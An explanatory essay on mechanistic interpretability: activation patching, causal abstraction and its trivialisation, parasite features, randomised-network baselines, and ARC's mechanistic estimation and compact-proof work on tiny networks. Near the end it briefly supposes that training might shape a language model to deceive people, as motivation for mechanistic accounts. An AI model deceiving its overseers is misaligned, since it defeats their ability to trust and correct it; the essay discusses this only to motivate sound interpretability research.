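Disabling part of a system can show that the part matters without showing what it does. In a 2017 study, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor whose workings are already known. They simulated the chip running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential for only one of the games. Such transistors do simple jobs, like helping to add numbers, which that game happens to depend on. If the chip had been a brain, someone might have concluded that they were specialised for the game.

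### Swapping activations between two inputs

Researchers can learn more about a part's role by giving it the value it would have had for a different input. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the part's activations. They then run the network on another input, the base, but replace the part's activations with the recorded ones and let the computation continue. This is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching.

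Suppose we suspect that part of a model records whether to carry a one. The base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. If we copy the suspected part from the source into the base, the model should add 2 and 6 without the carry and answer 81. Neither sum has that answer, so it would be hard to explain the result as the source's answer being copied across.

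To test a whole explanation this way, we need an algorithm that predicts the result of each swap. Geiger and colleagues give a small example. It takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match. It outputs yes if both checks gave the same result. They also describe a network that carries out this algorithm, with four inputs, two layers of four units each and one output.

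The first unit in the network's first layer gives the first input minus the second, or 0 if that would be negative. The second unit does the same with the inputs reversed. Both are therefore 0 when the first two inputs match, and one is positive otherwise. The third and fourth units compare the last two inputs in the same way. The table shows what happens when we copy the values of the first two units from a source into a base.

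| Run | Inputs | First pair matches | Last pair matches | First-layer units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | yes | no | 0, 0, 0, 1 | no |
| Source | 0, 1, 1, 1 | no | yes | 0, 1, 0, 0 | no |
| Base with the source's first two units | 1, 1, 0, 1 | no | no | 0, 1, 0, 1 | yes |

The algorithm predicts a yes in the last row because neither pair now matches, and the network gives the same answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source. If we match the algorithm's first check to the first two units, the two agree in all 256.

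If we matched the check to the first unit alone, they would agree in only 176 cases, or 68.75 per cent. A part that did nothing would still score 50 per cent, because in half of the combinations the first pair matches in both inputs or in neither, so the swap should change nothing.

### From swaps to causal abstraction

Causal abstraction generalises this test. It is a mapping from a network to a simpler algorithm under which interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

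τ(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>).

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms, and ω translates the intervention. We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm with it.

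In the simplest version, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of units, and the groups don't overlap. Real networks are rarely arranged this way, because a piece of information may be spread over many units, and one unit may carry several. Researchers therefore often recode a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, swap some of those numbers and convert the result back. The recoding is called an alignment map. In a method called distributed alignment search, they train the map so that the network's answers after a swap agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

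Recoding can make a system appear to contain a step that it lacks. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same four-input problem that checks whether the first pair matches, but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without a separate check on the last pair. The result of the first check equals the final answer exactly when the last pair matches, so a recoding that treats this equality as a part of the circuit makes the circuit appear to run the algorithm with two separate checks.

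Interventions on the recoded circuit match interventions on the algorithm perfectly. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that such agreement doesn't show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables, so researchers also have to justify the mapping.

### Many explanations for one small network

If several incompatible explanations pass the same test, we can't use that test to tell which is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many explanations would pass, using a network small enough that they could list the candidates. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

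There is more than one way to compute XOR. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and answers yes if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and answers yes if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but when both inputs are true, both of the first algorithm's checks succeed and both of the second's fail. An explanation that the network uses one of these algorithms is therefore a definite claim about what happens inside it.

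Méloux and colleagues first listed every circuit, meaning a subset of the network's units and connections, and tested whether it could compute XOR with everything else removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. For each of these, they then looked for interpretations, which label the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in a way that is consistent with the units' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all. They counted interpretations as the same if they differed only by swapping the names 0 and 1.

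They also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. These included mappings for both algorithms, so the test did not establish which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. None of these networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping.

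When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though the effect levelled off after four gates. They had expected a drop because a network with more to do should have less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so they might allow fewer explanations than their size suggests. But many explanations remained in a larger network that the researchers trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

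Some of these explanations may not be rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its only input into two units, A and B, and outputs true if either unit is true. Either unit alone is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour. We can't choose between the two explanations by preferring the smaller circuit, because the circuits are the same size.

An intervention can show which explanation is correct. If we set A to true when the input is false, the network outputs true. A circuit containing only B predicts false, so it is wrong. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves only the explanation that includes both.

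Many of the 85 XOR circuits may be related in this way, since the researchers tested only whether each could compute XOR by itself. The 159 mappings are harder to reconcile because they had already passed a test with swapped activations. In the example with A and B, we also knew which interventions would separate the candidates. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal a backup pathway, which may become active only in some contexts.

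Similar disagreements have come up in ordinary research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two papers on the same algorithmic task that seemed to give valid explanations of the same model but proposed incompatible mechanisms.

### A mapping that does the algorithm's work

Early philosophical accounts of computation faced a version of this problem. They held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links the system's states to the computation's. Geiger and colleagues recount that a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded by requiring the causal relations among a system's parts to match the structure of the computation.

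Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but it can become trivial too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, with perfect agreement under interchange interventions, if the alignment map may be arbitrarily complex. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with pieces of text.
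- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof starts from the fact that a layer's activations identify the input. A complex enough map can therefore recover the input from them and compute the value of every variable in the algorithm, even if the network never computed those values.

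The map recodes each layer as a list of numbers, one for each of the algorithm's variables in that layer plus at least one extra. Each number is a code that identifies the input. After a swap, the list mixes codes from different inputs. In the four-input example, the number for the first check would identify the source, and the others would identify the base. Such mixtures don't occur in ordinary use, so the map can convert them back into any activations at all without affecting the network's normal behaviour.

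The codes show which inputs the swap combined, and that determines the algorithm's answer. The map converts the mixture into activations that make the network give this answer, which exist by the third assumption. The map must also convert different mixtures into different activations. There are always enough activations for this, because the mixtures can be put in a numbered list, while the activations that lead to a given answer are too many for even an infinite list.

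The map therefore contains the correct response to every swap, much as Block's conversation machine contains every reply. The network does little more than output the answer, so perfect accuracy under these conditions is no evidence of how the network works.

Most of the assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost certainly meet the second one before training, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output. The fifth is necessary because the network and the algorithm must agree when nobody intervenes, so "any algorithm" means any that gives the right answers for a task the network can already do.

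The researchers also ran experiments on networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the person mentioned first or second does the giving, then answers with the other name.

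Pythia models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy when the alignment maps were complex. The two smallest models failed to learn the task even after full training, and scored lower than their untrained versions. A high score therefore does not prove that a network uses the algorithm.

One remedy is to require that the map also work on new cases. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently captured something about the particular names instead of a general rule about who gives and who receives.

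The new cases have to be different enough to expose this problem. In the main experiments, the researchers had also tested the maps on examples held out from training, but those tests didn't reveal it.

### Restricting the mapping

Another remedy is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. With linear maps, the accuracy for the largest Pythia model roughly followed the model's own progress at the task during training, as we would expect if the maps captured something the model had learned.

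But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other forms, such as numbers arranged along a helix. Linear maps may therefore miss real information, while unrestricted maps can find an algorithm that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards linear maps for the Pythia results, but admit that they can't formally justify the preference.

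The choice of map also affects where in a network researchers find a computation. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, researchers using linear maps had much more difficulty finding the comparisons in the third layer than in earlier ones. With complex maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

More recent work shows that linear maps can be misleading too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, had a language model complete sentences such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". They tested the hypothesis that the model uses a singular verb for men and a plural verb for women. No competent model of English does this, yet they found a linear map that seemed to confirm it. Swapping in the value from a sentence about a woman made a plural verb more likely.

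A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer contains a number *g*, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and a number *n*, which makes the verb plural if it is positive. The subject is always singular, so *n* is always −3. The map records *g* and *n* − 3*g*, and converts them back by adding 3*g* to the second number. This restores the exact value of *n* as long as nobody has changed either recorded number.

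For a sentence about a man, the map gives −1 and 0. If we replace the −1 with a 1 from a sentence about a woman, the map converts the pair back to *g* = 1 and *n* = 3, and the verb becomes plural. The connection between *g* and *n* exists only in the map, but the swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines one direction in the activations that distinguishes the inputs with another that steers the output, although the model doesn't connect them.

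The same thing can happen with a more reasonable hypothesis than the claim about men and women. Sutter and colleagues looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. Earlier work had failed to find one using maps that only rotate the activations. When they also allowed a linear change to two of the rotated numbers, they found a feature that seemed to control the carry. Swapping it changed the total by 10, as in the example with 27 + 64.

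They then removed the two dimensions that contained this feature. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly seemed to need them for addition. They also linked the same carry signal to changes other than 10, which would make no sense if it represented a carry. A researcher who relied on the swaps alone would have concluded that Llama carries a one, but that evidence would have been as misleading as Claude's own explanation of how it added 36 and 59.

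The small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama must handle carries somehow to add so accurately, but the experiment shows that it probably doesn't use this feature to do so.

Sutter and colleagues suggest another way to spot parasites, by checking where ordinary inputs lie before any swap. When they studied real agreement between subjects and verbs, sentences with plural subjects were already in the region where the model produces plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, ordinary inputs fell into two groups, but neither lay in the region that would produce the predicted change, so an intervention had to move them there.

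### Plausible findings in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. This happened because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of finding a pattern by luck, a thousand tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false patterns.

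*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from research on neural networks. Several methods, including feature attributions and searches for circuits, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. So can sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. This is a reason not to trust a feature just because it seems meaningful.

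The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and comparing the results. If *B* is the number of randomised networks and *k* is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

(1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

A low p-value means that the trained network's score would be unusual for a randomised one. If none of 20 randomised networks scores as high as the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If they all score 100 per cent, as the randomised Pythia models did with complex maps, the p-value is 1, and a perfect score for the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

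The authors tried this on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a piece of information off a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn which patterns go with bad reviews.

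In a test on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised copies. The other layers also contained information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the words themselves.

Researchers also tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are in the world. A probe given only the model's initial representation of each place name, before any layer had processed it, explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. When the researchers kept these representations but randomised the layers, the figure fell to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and clearly better towards the end. The model had therefore learned some geography, but comparing the results only with guessing would have credited the layers with much information that was already in the initial representations.

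Besides comparing a model with a random network, researchers can randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a version of the model from partway through training. These comparisons are useful for different questions. For example, a network from early in training can help show whether a mechanism appears when the model acquires a skill.

The paper calls these checks a low bar. They can rule out explanations that fit almost any network, but they don't help us choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network much better than a random network.

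### Choosing between explanations

When several theories fit the data, scientists often compare them by other qualities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this idea to neural networks. The qualities they call explanatory virtues include simplicity, scope and fruitfulness. An explanation has scope if it can explain many different observations together, and it is fruitful if it succeeds on data that nobody had when it was devised. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 has scope because it helps explain both Haiku's sums and its answer about *Polymer*.

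They also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that small changes make them worse. They score an explanation by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score.

Suppose an explanation predicts the results of 256 swaps, giving each prediction a 90 per cent chance of being right, and one prediction fails. Adding an exception for that swap would improve the fit by about 3.3 bits, because the probability given to the actual outcome would rise from 0.1 to 1. But specifying one swap out of 256 takes 8 bits alone, so the exception would make the score worse. A rule that corrected many failures at once could improve the score despite its extra length.

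By this standard, the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem are very poor explanations if we count the map as part of the explanation. The algorithm may be short, but the map has to contain the answer to every swap. The map that failed on new names was also unfruitful.

The virtues help less with the XOR network. Simplicity can mean fewer parts, a shorter description or a shorter program that generates the explanation, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring circuits with fewer parts did not single out one explanation. They also ask why one extra unit should be enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. In the network with two identical units, no standard that treats them alike can favour A over B.

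*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore asks researchers to state which interventions an explanation has to predict, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they count errors. Interchange intervention accuracy reflects one set of these choices. If several explanations remain, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method found. This advice applies even if a network has one true algorithm, because researchers would still need evidence to single it out.

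*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also accepts that a network and an algorithm can have more than one valid alignment. It compares circuits using simplified versions of their layers' representations, which are easier to work with than the full circuits.

We might also accept several explanations if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps us control it. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Similarly, when critics showed that the interventions used in distributed alignment search could activate normally dormant pathways, researchers defending the method replied in part that the resulting explanations were still useful for prediction and control.

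This is reasonable as long as the explanations make the same predictions about everything we intend to do with the network. The two formulations of mechanics make the same predictions for every experiment, but the circuits containing only A or only B do so only while both units are working normally. An engineer who trusted the circuit containing only A might delete A to stop a behaviour, and B would keep producing it.

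## Definitions that give understanding a number

Incompatible explanations of a network can pass the same activation-swapping test, and passing doesn't show how much of the network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by what it lets someone calculate. They choose a fact about the network's behaviour, such as how often it gives the right answer, and ask how accurately, and with how little computation, the explanation lets someone derive that fact from the weights.

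The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety theory, has developed this idea in the most detail. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) equates an explanation of a trained network with a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

### Deducing a number instead of sampling it

A mechanistic estimate is a number deduced from the structure of a computation. The usual alternative is sampling, or running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling relies on the assumption that untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

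ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a second program checks a model's outputs and flags one as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one output in a million, and the conditions are independent, so the chance of a catastrophe is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating this by sampling alone would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs. Someone who has studied the model and the checker, and so knows that the conditions are independent, needs only about 3 million runs, a million to estimate the chance of each condition.

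The estimate would be rough, since a million runs would produce only about one instance of each condition. It also depends heavily on the claim that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the real chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, offers a working rule: never assume that behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have seen. It applies the rule to the question of how many whole numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors.

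Suppose we check 1,000 of these numbers and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. A sampler would estimate that 52 per cent of all the numbers have an even number of prime factors. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the two kinds are equally common and that one number's result doesn't help predict another's. It counts the surplus of 40 and assumes an equal split among the rest, which gives 50.000002 per cent. Both methods can use the same 1,000 randomly chosen numbers, but they infer different things about the other billion.

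An estimator like this can be badly wrong if its starting assumption is wrong. Suppose a network outputs 1 on every possible input, but a crude analysis gives an estimated average of 0. After checking a hundred inputs, the estimate would still be close to 0 unless the estimator also had an explanation of why the other inputs produce 1.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that for every kind of network there is a mechanistic procedure that, given the right explanation, can deduce an estimate of the average output at least as accurate as the one sampling gives with a similar amount of computing. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

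To state this in symbols, let *M*<sub>*θ*</sub> be a network with weights *θ*, and let *x* be a random input. The estimator *G* receives the weights, an explanation *π* and a tolerance *ε*. A first version of the principle requires that

(*G*(*θ*, *π*, *ε*) − E<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*)])² ≤ *ε*² Var<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*)],

where E is an average and Var a variance. The right-hand side is the squared error we would expect from sampling with 1/*ε*² runs. *G* may take about as long as those runs would, and the explanation's length may be at most proportional to the number of weights.

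For example, if a network answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, the variance of its score on a random question is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Averaging ten thousand runs gives an expected squared error of 0.09 / 10,000 = 0.000009, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points. *G* must be at least that accurate in roughly the same time.

This version fails because the explanation could simply contain the answer. Someone could write "90 per cent" in *π*, and *G* could copy it out without learning anything about the network. ARC's solution is to split the input into two parts, a context *c* and a remainder *x*, and to ask about a context chosen at random:

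E<sub>*c*</sub>[(*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − E<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ *ε*² E<sub>*c*</sub>[Var<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*c*, *x*)]].

The same explanation now has to help answer many questions. A context of 100 bits has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible values, so *π* can't list an answer for each one.

ARC bases the principle on the idea that a result too unlikely to be chance must have a cause, which the explanation can describe. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, but a simple analysis predicts 50 per cent. Perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The explanation then only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't affect the output. *G* can find the 49 per cent by trying all 1,024 combinations, whereas a sampler would need about 10,000 runs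 to detect the difference.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the principle, in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as the weights change, using about as much computing as the training itself. ARC's other reason for tracking training is that the finished weights may be impossible to interpret. Cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs, and something similar could happen to a network's weights.

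The principle remains a conjecture, and a stronger one is false. ARC had hoped that mechanistic estimates could always beat sampling by a small, logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports several problems where this is possible and a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found. The counterexample doesn't affect the weaker claim that mechanistic estimates can match sampling.

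### Counting surprise

Matching the accuracy of sampling doesn't show that an explanation is complete. ARC uses a second measure for that, which it calls surprise accounting. It asks how surprising the network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The unit of surprise is the bit, which is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land heads. An explanation's total in bits rises whenever it relies on something about the network that could easily have been otherwise, and whenever it leaves something to chance.

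ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) uses the example of a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as the result of a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

A simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This explanation takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. It reduces the surprise of the results to 256 × log<sub>2</sub>(4/3) bits, so the total falls to about 107 bits. A better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, so the final gate always receives one true input and outputs "true". Checking that the gates match up in this way brings the explanation to 23 bits and reduces the surprise to zero.

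ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation used to select it. If training was as selective as picking the best of about a thousand random networks, it supplied 10 bits. An explanation that leaves a total surprise of 50 bits for such a network must be treating something as a coincidence when it has a simpler cause.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

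AlgZoo is a collection of tiny networks that ARC released in January 2026 to test these ideas. The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second-largest. The smallest of these has 10 parameters (weights) and reads only two numbers, so it has to output the position of the smaller one. It gets about 1 in 13,000 pairs wrong.

ARC also used its analysis of this network to build a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow. It has two internal units. If the first number is 3, the units hold 3 and 0. When the next number arrives, the first unit takes that number, subtracts its own old value and adds the other unit's old value. The second unit computes the negative of that result. In both units, a negative result becomes 0. If the next number is 5, the units now hold 2 and 0. The score for the first position is the first unit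 minus the second, or 2, and the score for the second position is −2, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 was.

The trained network works in much the same way, but its weights are less tidy. ARC first checked the signs of all 10 weights and whether each of the four connections between the units was stronger or weaker than 1. These 14 yes-or-no facts cost 14 bits. They imply that the difference between the network's two scores always has the form

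*a*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>,

where *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> are the inputs and both coefficients are positive. The coefficients take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs.

In four of the regions, one input is clearly larger, and the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. Checking this adds 4 bits. The other two regions contain the pairs of nearly equal numbers, where the network is accurate only if the coefficients are nearly equal too. In each of these regions, the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2<sup>11</sup>, a coincidence that counts as 11 bits, so the two regions add 22 bits. The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits.

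The same facts give the error rate. The network is wrong only when a pair of inputs falls in one of two thin wedges between the line where the two inputs are equal and the line where the network's answer changes. The wedges cover about 1 part in 2π × 2<sup>11</sup> of the plane, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Matching this estimate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs instead of a handful of calculations.

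ARC calls this full understanding because almost no surprise remains and 40 bits is plausibly what training had to supply. Training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to get such a low error rate, so those 22 bits don't suggest a missing explanation. The argument is reasonable, but ARC didn't measure how selective the training was. The method also amounts to checking every region one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially in deeper networks, and the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to write down the weights.

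The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases. Its estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and ARC considers the network "more-or-less" fully understood, though with less confidence.

This approach failed on a network with 432 parameters. The network has 16 internal units, reads 10 numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the units do. One holds the largest number before the most recent one, or 0 if none of those earlier numbers is positive. Others are based on the largest number when a different entry is left out. This is useful because leaving out the largest number in a list reveals the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that was right 99 per cent of the time.

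But most of the other 11 units had more complicated connections, and small errors in the approximations added up. ARC could not use what it knew to produce an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, and it challenged others to produce one as efficient as sampling. One reader later found a formula that closely fitted the activations of some units, but called the explanation far from complete. A formula fitted to activations would also have to be derived from the weights to count as a mechanistic estimate. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution.

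The task is easy for a large language model, so ARC regards understanding such networks as practically a prerequisite for fully explaining language models. ARC released AlgZoo during a debate over whether to aim for complete explanations or useful partial ones. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards nearer-term safety work, as Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

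### Short proofs with tight bounds

Another way to measure understanding is to ask for a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then looked for proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Each proof relies on a program that reads the network's weights and calculates this bound. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

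The longest proof runs the network on all 64<sup>4</sup> inputs, about 17 million, and gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. At the other extreme, anyone can prove that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent without examining the network. Shorter proofs with useful bounds have to use something about how the network works.

All 151 networks used much the same method. They attended more to larger numbers and copied whatever they attended to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4, so a 60 received over 200,000 times as much as a 50. The researchers used this account to write 102 kinds of proof, including the following.

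| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network's workings | 2<sup>47</sup> (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separate paths for attending, copying and passing on the last number | 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | More detail about how attention grows with the size of a number | 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

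The cubic proof is much shorter because it doesn't have to check every input. If the network is right on certain sequences made from an input's numbers, with at most three different values in each, it must be right on that input too.

The researchers also counted how many free numbers each proof left unexplained, and shorter proofs tended to leave fewer. Among proofs of similar length, bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat compact proofs as a test of two explanatory virtues, accuracy (measured by the tightness of the bound) and simplicity (measured by the length of the proof). There is a trade-off between the two, so a better explanation gives a tighter bound at the same length or a shorter proof of the same bound.

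*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) shows that the test can detect gaps in an explanation. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape. The paper found a good deal of structure they had missed and used compact proofs to check its fuller account. The proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, and many of those for which they failed turned out not to fit the account.

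Proofs must allow for the worst case, which is a serious weakness. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which could shift a score by 1 in either direction. If the effects are unrelated, they will mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 10. A proof has to allow for a shift of 100 unless it can rule that out. Gross and colleagues found that such errors can compound as they pass through a network, until the proof guarantees almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't compound in practice.

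Researchers also had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations of many layers into a shared set of features. The method gives useful bounds for some individual layers of a small language model, but the errors are too large for it to guarantee anything about the whole model.

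ARC, which funded the original work on compact proofs, thinks that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It prefers to assume that no further structure exists until someone points it out, much as a mathematician might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros without being able to prove it. When ARC applied this approach to the network that picks the largest number, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs were. However, the estimates aren't guaranteed, because a pattern that nobody has noticed can make them wrong in either direction.

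### Wide networks with random weights

Assuming there is no hidden structure is safest for a network that hasn't learned anything. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied how to estimate a particular network's average output over random inputs. The networks were multilayer perceptrons with random weights, simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

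Their method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. The description includes each unit's average, how strongly pairs of units vary together and, for greater accuracy, similar measures for groups of three or four. Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of fixed depth and large enough width *n*, the best version reaches a given small error about *n* times faster than sampling. The proof assumes that each unit's response is a polynomial, but the experiments mostly used the more common ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0.

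In networks with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling did. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method also often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers hadn't optimised the code for the hardware.

The gains were largest for rare events. In one experiment, the method used about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was below 30 per cent. Sampling with the same amount of computing would have about a 1 per cent chance of producing even one such event.

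*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes similar successes on other random problems, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. ARC has launched a public contest to improve the network estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest's first networks had eight hidden layers, the depth at which sampling had started to outperform those estimates (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026).

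None of these problems involves anything a network has learned. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder next step. Training can make complicated relationships among many units important, and a method that tracks only the simplest relationships would miss them. ARC hopes that an explanation built during training could show which of these relationships to track, but it has yet to work this out for even one non-trivial example. The personal account of ARC's research says that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

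Language models add another difficulty, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help. ARC accepts the need to measure this by sampling. It would still insist on a mechanistic account of the model, because training has shaped the model to look good to people and might have shaped it to deceive them.

### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC is looking for explanations that an algorithm can use, and it doesn't expect people to read them. It thinks the structures inside large networks will generally be too complex for a person to understand fully. An explanation might be a formal text as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use it to calculate, for example, the chance of a catastrophic output.

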